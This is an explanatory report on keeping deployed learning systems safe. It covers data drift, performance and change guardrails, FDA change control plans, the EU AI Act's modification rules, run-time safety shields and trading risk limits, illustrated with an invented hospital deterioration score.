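# Behavioural guardrails and data-drift monitoring as requirements for deployed learning systems

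## Learning systems after deployment, shifting data and guardrails

A machine learning system takes its behaviour from data. Engineers collect past cases, fit a model whose numerical parameters turn inputs into an output, test the model on cases they held back, and release it. The test results may no longer hold if the provider (the organisation that develops or supplies the system) keeps changing the parameters, or if the cases that reach the system stop resembling those used to build it. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) add, in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US standards institute NIST, that most testing before release takes place in controlled settings, which leave out much of the variety of real use.

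Regulators and researchers have proposed two safeguards for the period after release. A behavioural guardrail is a preset limit on a system's actions, its measured performance or the size of its changes, with a required response when the system crosses the limit. Data-drift monitoring compares incoming data with a fixed earlier set and signals when the two differ. Medicine has the most developed rules on both, so most detailed proposals concern medical devices.

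This example uses an invented hospital score, with round numbers for easy arithmetic. The score estimates each patient's risk of deteriorating soon from 14 inputs, including heart rate, blood pressure, age and several laboratory values, and alerts a nurse when the risk passes a cut-off. The hospital is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The score covers 50 patients a day, of whom 2% deteriorate, an average of one event a day. Its sensitivity, the share of true events it flags, is 85%, so in a year with 365 events it flags about 310 and misses about 55.

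### Frozen, retrained and continuously learning systems

A frozen system keeps the parameters it had at approval, and regulators usually call it "locked". *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, a 2019 discussion paper from the US Food and Drug Administration, defines a locked algorithm as one that returns the same result whenever it receives the same input. The frozen hospital score meets this definition. A language model that picks its words partly at random can be frozen without meeting it, because its answers to the same question can vary while its parameters stay fixed.

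An adaptive system is one whose learned behaviour changes after deployment. It may change in steps, as it would if the provider of the hospital score gathered each quarter's outcomes, retrained the model, compared the new version with the old one and installed it. Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues (2026), in *Learning, Potential, and Retention*, list the usual reasons for such an update: a known change in the inputs, an observed fall in performance, a large stock of new data, or better technology. The system does not change between updates, so someone can test it then.

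A continuously learning system adjusts its parameters slightly with every patient whose outcome enters the record, so the score a nurse consults in the evening differs slightly from the morning's. In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) grant that such a system can react to a change on the next batch of data, but they are wary of using it in hospitals. It needs a steady supply of labels, the true outcomes against which staff check its outputs, and in medicine these are expensive or late. It is also hard to audit because it keeps changing, and it can adapt to random fluctuations and lose accuracy without anyone noticing.

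The term "adaptive" is used inconsistently. Burgon and colleagues reserve it for stepwise models, whereas FDA's glossary of digital health terms treats it as a synonym for continually learning. FDA's 2019 distinction between learning and updating may be more useful than either definition. Software can learn in the background for months while patients are exposed only to the old version, and their risk changes when the software is updated. It also matters who installs the update. IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), a draft from an international forum of medical device regulators, treats models that carry out their own updates separately from models that receive discrete ones.

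Freezing a system prevents untested changes to its parameters, but the hospital keeps changing. Patients get older, doctors order different blood tests, and clerks adopt new diagnostic codes. *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence* calls this temporal drift and separates it from setting drift, where the system is used somewhere unlike the place its training data came from. In both cases the same parameters produce worse answers. IMDRF also lists a less obvious cause of worse performance. A device may be only partly frozen because it contains another company's general-purpose model, and its performance can fall when that company changes the model.

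None of this necessarily produces an error message. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) describes silent failures, in which the software stays available and returns technically valid responses while their quality declines. For example, if the hospital's laboratory began reporting one blood value in different units, the system would process the new numbers as it did the old ones and keep displaying risks.

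### Covariate shift, label shift and concept drift

A distribution shift is a difference between the data engineers trained or tested a system on and the data it meets in use. Drift is such a shift developing over time. Let X stand for a patient's inputs and Y for the outcome. P(X) is then how often each combination of inputs occurs, P(Y) is how often each outcome occurs, and P(Y|X) is how likely an outcome is for a patient with given inputs. A further quantity, P(X|Y), describes what patients with a given outcome look like. The full pattern of the data factors in two ways:

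P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y|X) = P(Y) × P(X|Y)

*Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) defines each shift as a change in one factor of a pair while the other stays fixed. The remaining quantities usually change as a result, as the table shows.

| Shift | Inputs, P(X) | Outcomes, P(Y) | Inputs for a given outcome | Outcome for given inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | changes | may change | usually changes | same |
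| Label shift | usually changes | changes | same | usually changes |
| Concept drift (strict form) | same | may change | changes | changes |

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes, but the relation between inputs and outcome, P(Y|X), does not. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* gives an extreme case, in which non-obese older men use a blood glucose monitor that its manufacturer trained on obese younger men. Even if diabetes is equally common in both groups, performance can suffer because a model only approximates the relation between inputs and outcome, and does so best where it had plenty of training cases. This model had few cases similar to the older, thinner men.

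Label shift is a change in P(Y) with P(X|Y) fixed. Dolin and colleagues give the example of seasonal flu: there are more cases in winter, but a person with flu looks much the same in any month. Suppose the hospital's event rate doubles from 2% to 4% and deteriorating patients look the same as before. The score still flags 85% of them, but by Bayes' rule the odds of an event for any given set of readings rise in proportion to the overall odds, which have gone from 2:98 to 4:96. A patient whose readings used to imply a 10% risk now has a risk of about 18%, and a score that hasn't been updated still shows 10%. So label shift also changes P(Y|X), as *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) records in its comparison of the types of shift.

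Concept drift is a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes that a new event rate alone does not explain. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* gives the example of hospital census models, which forecast how many patients a hospital will hold, during the COVID-19 pandemic. Complications of the disease brought in more high-risk patients while people with milder illness stayed away, and the patterns in earlier data no longer held. This was not concept drift alone, because the mix of patients, and so P(X), also changed. Some authors therefore define the types of drift so that they can overlap. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) counts any change in P(X) over time as covariate drift and calls it "pure" only if P(Y|X) stays the same.

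For a clearer example, suppose doctors at the invented hospital start treating suspected sepsis an hour earlier. The mix of patients and their readings on arrival stay the same, but fewer patients deteriorate. A monitor that compares only inputs can't detect this change, because P(X) is unchanged. Detecting it requires data on outcomes, which arrive later.

### Limits on actions, on performance and on change

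Some guardrails apply to single actions. The hospital could require the score to give no risk estimate when more than three of its 14 inputs are missing, and could allow it to alert a nurse but never to change a drug dose. Software can enforce these rules at the moment of action without labels, but the rules don't ensure that the alerts are correct.

Limits on measured performance address that, but they can be checked only once outcomes are known. Dolin and colleagues distinguish two forms. The first limits decline from a baseline, so that M₀ − M₁ must not exceed a set margin, where M₀ is performance before release and M₁ is performance now. The second sets a minimum for M₁ regardless of the baseline. The choice matters when a provider sells the same score to several hospitals. If sensitivity falls from 92% to 84% at one hospital, the score breaks a five-point limit on decline but stays above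 a minimum of 80%. If it falls from 82% to 79% at another, the decline is within the limit but sensitivity is below the minimum.

A guardrail on change limits how far an update may move the system from the previous version or from the approved one. FDA's 2019 paper describes a "region of potential changes" around a device's original specification. This idea now takes the form of the predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which lists permitted changes and the tests each must pass. Another version of the guardrail would compare decisions case by case. If the old hospital score flagged 85 of 100 stored events and a retrained score also flags 85, sensitivity has not changed. But the retrained score may have caught all 15 events that the old one missed and missed 15 that the old one caught, so the alarm's decision would differ for 30 of the 100 patients. A performance limit would not detect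 this, but a rule that an update may reverse the decision in at most 5% of stored cases would block the update. This kind of guardrail does not apply to a frozen system, and in a continuously learning one the check has to run automatically before each adjustment takes effect.

### The parts of a requirement

The requirement "monitor for drift and keep performance acceptable" is too vague to enforce. Naveed and colleagues describe monitoring as a process that starts with expected behaviour, baselines and acceptable ranges, then moves to collecting evidence and taking corrective action. A rule that an inspector could apply needs about six parts, shown here for the hospital score.

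| Part | Example for the hospital score |
|---|---|
| Metric | Sensitivity to deterioration |
| Reference data | 10,000 patients from before release, with known outcomes |
| Threshold | Sensitivity more than five points below its level in the reference data |
| Time window | The most recent 90 days, recalculated weekly |
| Required response | Hospital suspends alerts within a day; provider investigates within 30 days |
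| Evidence kept | Inputs, risk shown, software version, staff action and outcome for each patient |

An average metric can stay level while performance worsens for one group of patients, so IMDRF wants indicators for clinically relevant subgroups as well as for all patients together, where feasible.

Staff compare incoming data with a fixed set of reference data. This set matters most when the system itself changes. Burgon and colleagues give a toy example in which measured performance rises from 0.6 to 0.8 after an update. If the provider replaced the test cases along with the model, the whole gain could come from easier cases.

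The threshold should mark a loss that matters to patients. At this hospital, a five-point drop in sensitivity would mean about 18 more missed events a year. A tighter threshold detects a decline sooner but raises the false alarm rate, which is how often a monitor signals a change when nothing has changed.

At one event a day, a week holds about seven events, so one additional miss lowers measured sensitivity by 14 percentage points. Over 90 days the same miss lowers it by about one point, but a serious fault may then run for weeks before measured sensitivity falls below the threshold. IMDRF's draft suggests a trigger that accounts for both concerns, namely degradation that recurs with a stated frequency over a stated period.

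If no response is required, crossing the threshold produces only a message. Naveed and colleagues list possible responses, including repairing the data, returning to an earlier version, retraining, and restricting what the system does. The rule also has to name who acts, since the provider knows the model while the hospital holds the outcomes. The records matter because an outsider who has the inputs, outputs, version numbers and outcomes can recalculate the sensitivity instead of relying on the provider's summary.

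A rule about data can have the same parts. The metric might be the distance between this month's blood pressure readings and those in the reference data. The response might be an investigation, since a difference in readings does not by itself show a worse score.

### Where the views divide

Rao and colleagues found broad agreement that deployed systems need monitoring, but much less agreement on who should monitor what, when and how. For adaptive systems, some would send each significant change back to the regulator before it is used on patients. Others would have the regulator approve a range of changes in advance, and *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) treats this as the decisive mechanism because ordinary approval assumes a product that does not change. A third approach relies on fixed limits that apply whatever the system has learned. Supporters of prescribed monitoring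 want the rules to name the tests. Dolin and colleagues would make statistical tests with known error rates standard, and *Beyond P-Values* (2026) proposes that regulators require continuing proof that performance stays within set bounds. Others would let each firm write its own monitoring plan, because it knows its product best, and have the regulator judge the plan. These positions are easy to combine, and FDA's 2019 proposal already included both advance approval and monitoring in use.

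They depend on different factual assumptions, though. Prescribed tests are of little use if they cannot detect shifts without constant false alarms, or if the shifts they detect are not consistently linked to harm. For example, the hospital's patient population can get older while the score works as well as before. Approving changes in advance is safe only if many small updates, each within its limits, do not add up to a worse system. Numerical thresholds require a task with a right answer. The hospital score has such a task, but a general-purpose model that drafts letters, writes code and operates other software often does not. All of these schemes need a regulator who can tell from outside whether a firm has complied, even though the firm and its customers hold nearly all the data.

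## Reviewing every change or approving a range of changes in advance

Test results apply only to the version tested. Once the provider of the hospital score retrains it, the 85% sensitivity reported before release was measured on a version the hospital no longer uses. The new version may well be better, but only a new test can show that, and the firm running the test usually wants to release the update. Supporters of frozen systems conclude that a regulator should approve one version and review each significant change before it reaches patients.

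### The case for reviewing each change

US regulation of medical devices started from this position. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, FDA generally requires a further submission when a manufacturer needs to change a device already on the market. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out the threshold. Broadly, a manufacturer must submit a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or a major change to the intended use, and it documents smaller changes in its own quality records. So even under this approach, the manufacturer is the first to judge which changes need a submission.

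A regulator that reviews every change sees test results, whereas one that approves a range of changes in advance sees only a description of tests that nobody has run yet. The firm later runs those tests and decides whether its own update has passed. A reviewer with the results might notice if the hospital score's provider had chosen an easy set of test patients, or had tried several versions and reported the luckiest, but a reviewer with only the plan could not.

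Retraining can also change a system in ways its developers did not intend. In a hypothetical case from FDA, similar to the hospital score, intensive care software sounds an alarm at the onset of physiological instability. The manufacturer retrains it on more data to improve sensitivity. Sensitivity and false alarms stay the same, but the new model predicts instability before it begins. Staff might reasonably respond differently to a forecast than to an alarm about current instability, and FDA would require a new submission before the manufacturer could sell the device for that use. The manufacturer noticed this welcome change, but worse performance in a group that the test set barely covers is easier to miss, and an outside reviewer provides another chance to catch it.

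Reviewing every change delays updates. A provider that retrained the hospital score every quarter would file up to four submissions a year, and patients would keep getting the older version during each review. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, write that under earlier rules an improvement could take years to enter an authorised product. Some of them work for the manufacturer of the product they studied, so the estimate comes from an interested party. But even a delay of months matters if the version in use is getting worse.

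### Risks that arise without an update

In *Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine*, Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2019) start from the "update problem", which is whether a regulator should authorise only the version a firm submitted or an algorithm that can learn and adapt. They respond by putting risk monitoring first, and they are concerned about unanticipated changes in how a system reacts or adapts to its surroundings. In remarks reprinted in Technology Networks' *Keeping Algorithms on Lockdown*, they warn that serious mistakes can come from small, often unrecognised changes to parameters or from new types of data.

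New data can cause such a mistake even when the approved software hasn't changed, as when the hospital's laboratory changes its units. A rule about updates wouldn't apply, so nobody would have to submit anything, and an inspector who checked the version number would find it correct. Such a rule can even prolong the harm, because if doctors change how they treat sepsis and the score needs retraining, the outdated version stays in use until the regulator finishes its review.

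This is a good argument against relying on update review alone, but a weaker one against having such review at all, because monitoring detects a bad update only after patients have been exposed to it. FDA has used both safeguards for a device much like the hospital score. Paulsen (2024), in *Approaches for managing changes for AI-enabled devices*, describes the device, Sepsis ImmunoScore, which helps assess whether a patient has sepsis or will develop it within 24 hours. FDA requires clinical testing before this type of device is sold and a plan for managing its performance afterwards.

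### How a predetermined change control plan works

Under a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), each update is still tested, but the regulator reviews the planned changes in advance. The US Congress gave these plans a legal basis in 2022, and a manufacturer now needs no new submission for a change that is consistent with an authorised plan. Plans are optional and cover changes that would otherwise need a submission, provided the device stays within its intended use. A plan has three parts, which FDA calls the description of modifications, the modification protocol and the impact assessment. FDA kept this basic structure when it reissued its guidance in August 2025, and IMDRF's *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026) recommends it to regulators in other countries. Neither document is binding.

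The description of modifications lists each planned change and the reason for it. FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. Suitable changes include retraining on new data of the same kind, accepting the same input from another make of scanner, and tuning the device for a subgroup of its original patients once there is enough data. FDA gives the example of software that analyses photographs of skin lesions for doctors. If the plan covers any ordinary camera above a minimum specification, the manufacturer can extend the software to two smartphones that meet it without a submission. It needs a submission to add a thermographic camera, which the plan does not mention, or to sell a version that patients use on their own.

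The description also states how often updates will come, whether they will be the same at every site, and whether people or software will install them. FDA is willing to consider plans for devices that update themselves, and suggests that manufacturers set "boundaries or guardrails" on the range of automatic updates. Paulsen adds that FDA would probably ask how specific the changes can be, how the manufacturer will monitor performance across sites, and how users will learn that the device has changed. US policy could therefore permit continuous learning, but the less a firm can say about what its device will learn, the harder this part of the plan will be to write.

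The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will make and test each change. It has four components:

- Data management covers how the firm will collect and label new cases, and how it will keep test cases away from the people developing the model.
- Retraining practices cover which parts of the model may change and what starts a retraining, such as a set quantity of new data or an observed drift.
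- Performance evaluation covers the metrics, the statistical tests and the acceptance criteria.
- Update procedures cover installation, notices to users and monitoring afterwards.

IMDRF wants acceptance criteria that are "quantitative, statistically sound, appropriate to the risk, and clinically meaningful". FDA wants the manufacturer to compare each new version with both the original device and the last modified version, because comparing it only with the last version could miss small losses in performance that add up over successive changes.

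The impact assessment weighs benefits and risks. For each change, the manufacturer compares the device with that change alone to the unmodified device. It then explains how the changes affect one another and what their combined effect would be. IMDRF asks for the combined effect only "where possible", which is realistic because the manufacturer writes the assessment before the new versions exist and has to predict their effects. In an ordinary submission, the manufacturer can assess a finished product.

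FDA also wants the protocol to state that if an update misses its acceptance criteria and the firm cannot resolve the problem, the firm will record the failure and not release the update. The firm may repeat the test if it traces the failure to a cause unrelated to the plan. This is sensible when, for example, someone loaded a corrupted file, but it is also a loophole, because a firm that keeps finding reasons to repeat a test will eventually pass by luck. An inspector could see this from the record of failed attempts.

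Departing from the protocol can require a new submission even when the plan lists the change. In another of FDA's examples, a manufacturer retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as its plan allows, but needs a new submission because it has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in the protocol. Releasing a significant change outside the plan would generally make the device "adulterated" and "misbranded" under US law, and FDA could seek a seizure or an injunction. Revising the plan usually requires a submission as well.

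US law also limits how far unreviewed updates can influence later products. Many makers bring a device to market by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has a PCCP, the maker must use the version FDA authorised before any changes under the plan. An updated version can be used for comparison only after FDA has cleared it in a later submission.

### A plan for the hospital score

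A short plan for the invented score might look like this.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Permitted change | Quarterly retraining on recent patients, with the same 14 inputs, patient group and purpose |
| Outside the plan | New inputs, use on children, forecasts further ahead, advice on drug doses |
| Test data | The 10,000 reference patients, about 200 of whom deteriorated, and a separate sample of recent patients that developers never see |
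| Acceptance criteria | Sensitivity less than three points below the original version and the last version, with 95% confidence; no increase in false alerts |
| Impact assessment | Expected effect on older patients, on nurses' workload, and of a year's updates together |
| Installation | Provider's staff install the update, notify the hospital a week ahead and keep the old version ready |
| If the update fails | Provider records the result, leaves the old version running and investigates |

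The words "with 95% confidence" mean that the test must allow for sampling error. Suppose the original version flags 170 of the 200 reference patients who deteriorated. A retrained version catches five that the original missed and misses four that it caught, for a total of 171. Sensitivity has risen by half a percentage point, but the two versions disagree on nine patients, and another sample might have favoured the original. The standard error of the difference is about √9 ÷ 200, or 1.5 points. The lower limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval is then 0.5 − 1.645 × 1.5, or about −2 points. The true loss is unlikely to reach three points, so the update passes on sensitivity.

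Suppose a different retrained version catches three patients that the original missed but misses six that the original caught, bringing its total to 167. The measured loss of 1.5 points looks acceptable, but the lower limit is about −4 points, so the update fails and the hospital keeps the old version.

With four times as many test patients and the same proportions, the lower limit would be about −2.7 points and the same update would pass, because the provider could be more certain that the loss was under three points. A regulator who approves a margin therefore has to approve the size of the test set too, and decide whether a loss of nearly three points is acceptable. At one event a day, that loss would mean about ten more missed patients a year.

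### An update made under a plan

A range of changes approved in advance can include a considerable redesign. In 2024, FDA authorised Fibresolve, a system that analyses chest CT scans to help diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (a scarring disease of the lungs), together with a PCCP. Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 adds a second model of a different design, which also takes the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (how much air the patient can breathe out). If these details are missing, the software uses version 1.

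Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. The protocol, fixed in advance, allowed version 2 to be at most ten percentage points worse.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom the system correctly clears. Both intervals lie well above −10, so version 2 passed. They also include zero, so the test did not establish that version 2 is better. Version 2 found three more cases of the disease and raised three fewer false alarms. The two versions disagreed on about ten patients and, judging by the published totals, version 2 was correct on about eight of them.

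The result is reassuring about this update, but the margin was wide. Version 1 found 41% of cases, so a true fall of ten points would mean missing nearly a quarter of the patients it detected. The margin came from the lower end of the confidence interval for version 1's performance, so it reflects the uncertainty of the earlier study. IMDRF's criteria would also require a clinical reason for accepting a loss of that size.

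The two versions were compared on the same 300 patients the manufacturer had used to validate version 1, drawn from registries and trials that enrolled patients between 2005 and 2018. Using the same patients made the comparison fair, because neither version had easier cases. However, old scans are weak evidence about people arriving at a hospital now, and each reuse gives developers another chance to learn what works on those particular patients. FDA asks manufacturers to guard against such learning and to add or substitute newer data. The hospital plan above therefore uses an old test set to check whether the model has got worse and a recent one to check whether it suits current patients.

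### How many devices have a plan

Few manufacturers have taken up the option. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, a research letter by Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), reports that 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI-enabled devices FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 had a PCCP (cited in Eglovitch, 2026, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*). The first came in the third quarter of 2023, more than a year before the final guidance.

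Adoption may be speeding up in radiology, the specialty with the most AI devices. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, a review with data to April 2026, found 34 radiology AI devices with plans, 22 of which FDA cleared in 2025. The 34 devices are a small share of the 870 radiology devices on FDA's list, many of which FDA authorised before plans were available.

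Dabek and colleagues call the low use a possible "missed opportunity" and suspect barriers that nobody has yet identified, since the process seemed accessible to manufacturers with different levels of experience. IMDRF notes that a plan takes longer to prepare, costs more at the start and makes the submission harder to review, which may discourage firms. It suggests that firms worried about a late launch could file the plan with their first change instead of with the original device. Some firms may also have little reason to write a plan because they don't expect to make significant changes to their device.

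Outsiders can see only part of what the plans contain. Public documents reported a list of modifications for 90% of the 43 devices, a protocol for those modifications for 83%, a way of notifying users for 74% and an impact assessment for 72%. In the radiology review, none of the public summaries included continuous performance monitoring or a preset level of drift that would trigger retraining. The full plans may contain both, since FDA lets manufacturers withhold trade secrets, but a hospital can't use an unpublished threshold to choose between two products. FDA's public database also didn't match the individual summaries for nine of the 34 devices, so counting the plans required manual checking.

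The number of plans is weak evidence about safety. Better evidence would be how many updates firms tested under their plans, how many failed, and how patients fared with the updates that passed.

### Rules outside the United States

A manufacturer that sells in several countries cannot assume that one plan will be accepted everywhere. IMDRF warns that some regulators may not accept PCCPs, and that those that do may differ on which changes need review. Some may not permit changes tailored to a single hospital. Canadian and UK regulators joined FDA in 2023 in publishing guiding principles for PCCPs. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* reports that these principles call for planned changes to be clearly defined and verifiable. The shared principles make it easier to write one plan for the three countries, but they do not authorise any update.

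The EU has two sets of rules to reconcile. Under its medical device regulation, manufacturers handle changes mainly through their quality management systems, overseen by a notified body, an organisation designated to assess products before sale. The AI Act has a separate test, "substantial modification", and *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* finds no direct equivalent for it in the device rules. There is EU guidance on significant changes to devices, but it concerns older certificates during a transitional period. The maker of the hospital score might therefore have to assess the same quarterly update under two tests.

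### Foreseen changes under the EU's AI Act

Article 3(23) of the AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements before it goes on sale. The change must also either affect the system's compliance or alter the purpose for which it was assessed. Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system is substantially modified. Under the same article, changes to a system that continues to learn do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance, had them assessed at the start and described them in the technical documentation. Recital 128, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, gives the same exemption. These rules will apply to high-risk systems from late 2027 or 2028 under a recent political agreement.

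The exemption resembles a PCCP, but the Act doesn't specify how detailed the advance description must be. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels research centre CERRE, points out that this gives providers a strategic choice. A provider that describes a wide range of future changes will face fewer new assessments. If assessors accept a phrase like "periodic retraining to maintain performance", the provider of the hospital score could install almost any retrained model. If they insist on margins and test data, the EU's system would work much like the FDA's.

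CERRE shows how uncertain the boundary is with a retailer that buys a system to rank applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer then uses it to assess existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance and performance records, and adds a feature that analyses candidates' videos. If the original assessment did not anticipate these changes, they probably amount to a substantial modification. CERRE then considers smaller changes, for which the answer is less clear:

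| Change | Source of doubt |
|---|---|
| The retailer uses the system for all its advertised jobs | The software and the type of data stay the same, but it affects more people |
| The retailer retrains it on the latest twelve months of applications | This looks like maintenance, but performance may shift between demographic groups |
| The retailer changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off | The vendor supplied the controls, but the risks may change |
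| The vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model | It arrives as an upgrade, but accuracy may change significantly |

A numerical criterion would settle some of these cases. For the retraining, the vendor could have specified in advance how much selection rates may change for each demographic group. A numerical criterion would help less with the wider range of jobs, where the dispute is about the system's purpose.

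The answer also determines who has the legal duties. A customer that makes a substantial modification becomes the provider of the modified system and must have it assessed. A hospital that retrained the score on its own patients' data could become the provider, with much less access to the original design than the company that built it.

CERRE asks the EU's AI Office to publish criteria, worked examples and lists of changes that do and do not count, with numerical thresholds where feasible. It would keep routine updates outside the regime, and mentions periodically reassessing many small updates as a possible backstop. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the members that supported or gave input to the paper's series. Large technology firms would benefit from a narrow definition, although CERRE describes its research as independent. CERRE reasonably argues that firms may put off improvements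 if every update risks a new assessment, but evidence of how often that happens would strengthen the argument.

### When one update affects several systems

Another of CERRE's examples would cause trouble for a regulator under either approach. A hospital uses four AI systems from different vendors for its surgical patients:

- System A estimates the risk of death or major complications before surgery.
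- System B suggests anaesthetic doses during the operation, and is more cautious with patients whom System A rates as high risk.
- System C watches for deterioration on the ward, and uses tighter alarm thresholds for patients in System A's high-risk class.
- System D helps to allocate beds, partly on the basis of System C's output.

Each vendor has had its own system assessed, and each system works acceptably alone. The provider of System A then recalibrates it on a larger and more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The provider had declared this kind of update in advance, so it is probably not a substantial modification. But Systems B and C now receive risk ratings with a different meaning. Both may be working outside the range of inputs on which their vendors validated them, and System C can get worse even though nobody has changed it.

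For example, suppose System A used to place 30 of every 100 patients in its high-risk class and now places 20 there. System C applies looser thresholds to the ten who moved, so it alerts nurses later if those patients deteriorate. All ten may belong in the lower class based on their risk of death or major complications. But the vendor of System C chose its thresholds when those patients were in the high-risk class, and nobody has tested whether the looser ones are safe for them. The authorised improvement to System A has therefore caused a distribution shift for System C.

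In *The Need For a System View to Regulate Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning-Based Software* (2020), Gerke, Babic and colleagues had already called for regulators to look beyond the single product. FDA's guidance goes some way towards this. One question it suggests for a modification protocol is whether the manufacturer needs to test the software together with other equipment that uses its output. The manufacturer can run such a test only if it knows what that equipment is. According to CERRE, the AI Act contains little on how companies along the supply chain should tell one another about modifications.

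Reviewing the update individually would not solve this. A regulator examining System A's new version would see better accuracy for elderly patients and have good reason to approve it. Only the hospital is certain to know that the four systems are connected. It could check for the problem if the provider of System A supplied old and new ratings for the same patients before installation, and if the vendors of Systems B and C agreed to test their products on the new ratings.

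## Fixed limits on what the system may do

Reviewing an update and approving it in advance both depend on someone working out what the new version will do. A hard limit doesn't require this. If separate software blocks every insulin dose above three units, a pump can't deliver four, whether its controller never changes, is updated every quarter or learns from every meal.

Engineers can also inspect such a limit without understanding the model behind it. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), a tutorial on safety filters for control systems, notes that methods for verifying new kinds of controller have arrived years or decades after the controllers themselves. If engineers design the filter separately, they can verify it and use the new controller sooner. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) applies the idea to reinforcement learning, in which software learns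 by trial and error which actions earn a reward. Its "shield" depends on a written safety requirement, a simplified model of the surroundings, and the inputs and outputs it monitors, but not on the details of the learning algorithm. A regulator could therefore approve the shield once and let the provider of an adaptive system retrain the model behind it.

### How a run-time check works

The check runs each time the system is about to act:

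1. The learned controller proposes an action.
2. A separate checker reads the current state of the system and works out where the action would lead.
3. If the result lies within the permitted set, the checker passes the action unchanged.
4. If not, the checker substitutes a safe fallback, or stops the system and calls a person.

Two kinds of fallback are common. A "Simplex" design switches to a simpler backup controller, which for an insulin pump might be a standard preset dose. The other kind changes the proposed action only as far as safety requires, for example by reducing a requested dose of four units to three. *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (2021) describes a primary controller designed for performance and a filter that determines the final commands sent to the spacecraft's thrusters.

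Designers usually want the checker to interfere as little as possible. *Follow the STARs* (2025) describes shields as intervening only when the system would otherwise violate its requirement. This keeps most of the learned controller's benefit but lets the controller work right up to the boundary, where a mistake in drawing the boundary matters most.

### The condition for a guarantee

The checker can guarantee safety only if every permitted state has at least one available action that is certain to keep the system in the permitted set. If the system starts inside the set, the checker can then keep it there by finding such an action at every step. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) states the classical result that a simple local check yields global safety, though only within the assumed model.

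The condition rules out some limits that look sensible. Suppose a spacecraft approaches a station and its thrusters can reduce its speed by at most 0.05 metres per second each second. At speed v it needs v² ÷ 0.1 metres to stop. A rule that only forbids hitting the station would permit a speed of 5 metres per second at a distance of 100 metres, even though the craft needs 250 metres to stop and can no longer avoid a collision. The permitted set must also exclude states from which the craft cannot stop in time, which means a speed limit of about 3.2 metres per second at that distance. If a fault halves the braking power, the craft needs about 200 metres to stop from that speed, but a checker that still uses the old figure will permit it.

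*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* acknowledges that the method's main downside is the need to supply an approximate model of which actions are unsafe and when. That need is unavoidable if an action's safety depends on the situation. Shielding may reduce performance only slightly, since the shielded systems did at least as well as the unshielded ones in all the paper's test scenarios.

### Legal limits on automated trading

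Financial regulators have required checks of this kind for more than a decade. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5 in 2010 for brokers with direct access to exchanges (*17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011). *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) is the EU equivalent for firms that trade by algorithm.

| | US Rule 15c3-5 | EU Regulation 2017/589 |
|---|---|---|
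| Single orders | Reject orders outside price or size limits | Block orders outside limits on price, value or volume |
| Totals and repetition | Reject orders that exceed credit or capital thresholds, or that look like duplicates | Limit messages; disable a system after a set number of repeated executions until designated staff re-enable it |
| Monitoring | Surveillance staff receive trade reports immediately | Trader and independent risk staff monitor in real time, with alerts within five seconds |
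| Emergency stop | Not specified | Firm can immediately cancel any or all unexecuted orders |
| Yearly review | Firm reviews its controls and chief executive certifies them | Firm assesses itself and senior management approves the report |

The US rule also puts the financial controls under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so a customer whose orders pass through the broker cannot loosen them. Neither set of rules depends on how the software chose the order, so a size limit works the same way for a fixed formula and for a model that retrains overnight. Limits are easier to set for an order, which has a price, a size and a direction, than for a general-purpose AI agent, whose actions are much harder to list.

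Both leave the numbers largely to the firm. The US thresholds must be "appropriate" and the controls "reasonably designed", so a small broker and a large bank can set different limits, but a firm can also set poor ones.

### Knight Capital's missing block

On 1 August 2012, a software error at the broker Knight Capital led to losses of more than $460 million. Knight's system did not use machine learning, but its failure is still a useful case for studying limits because the US rule already applied. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the failure in detail.

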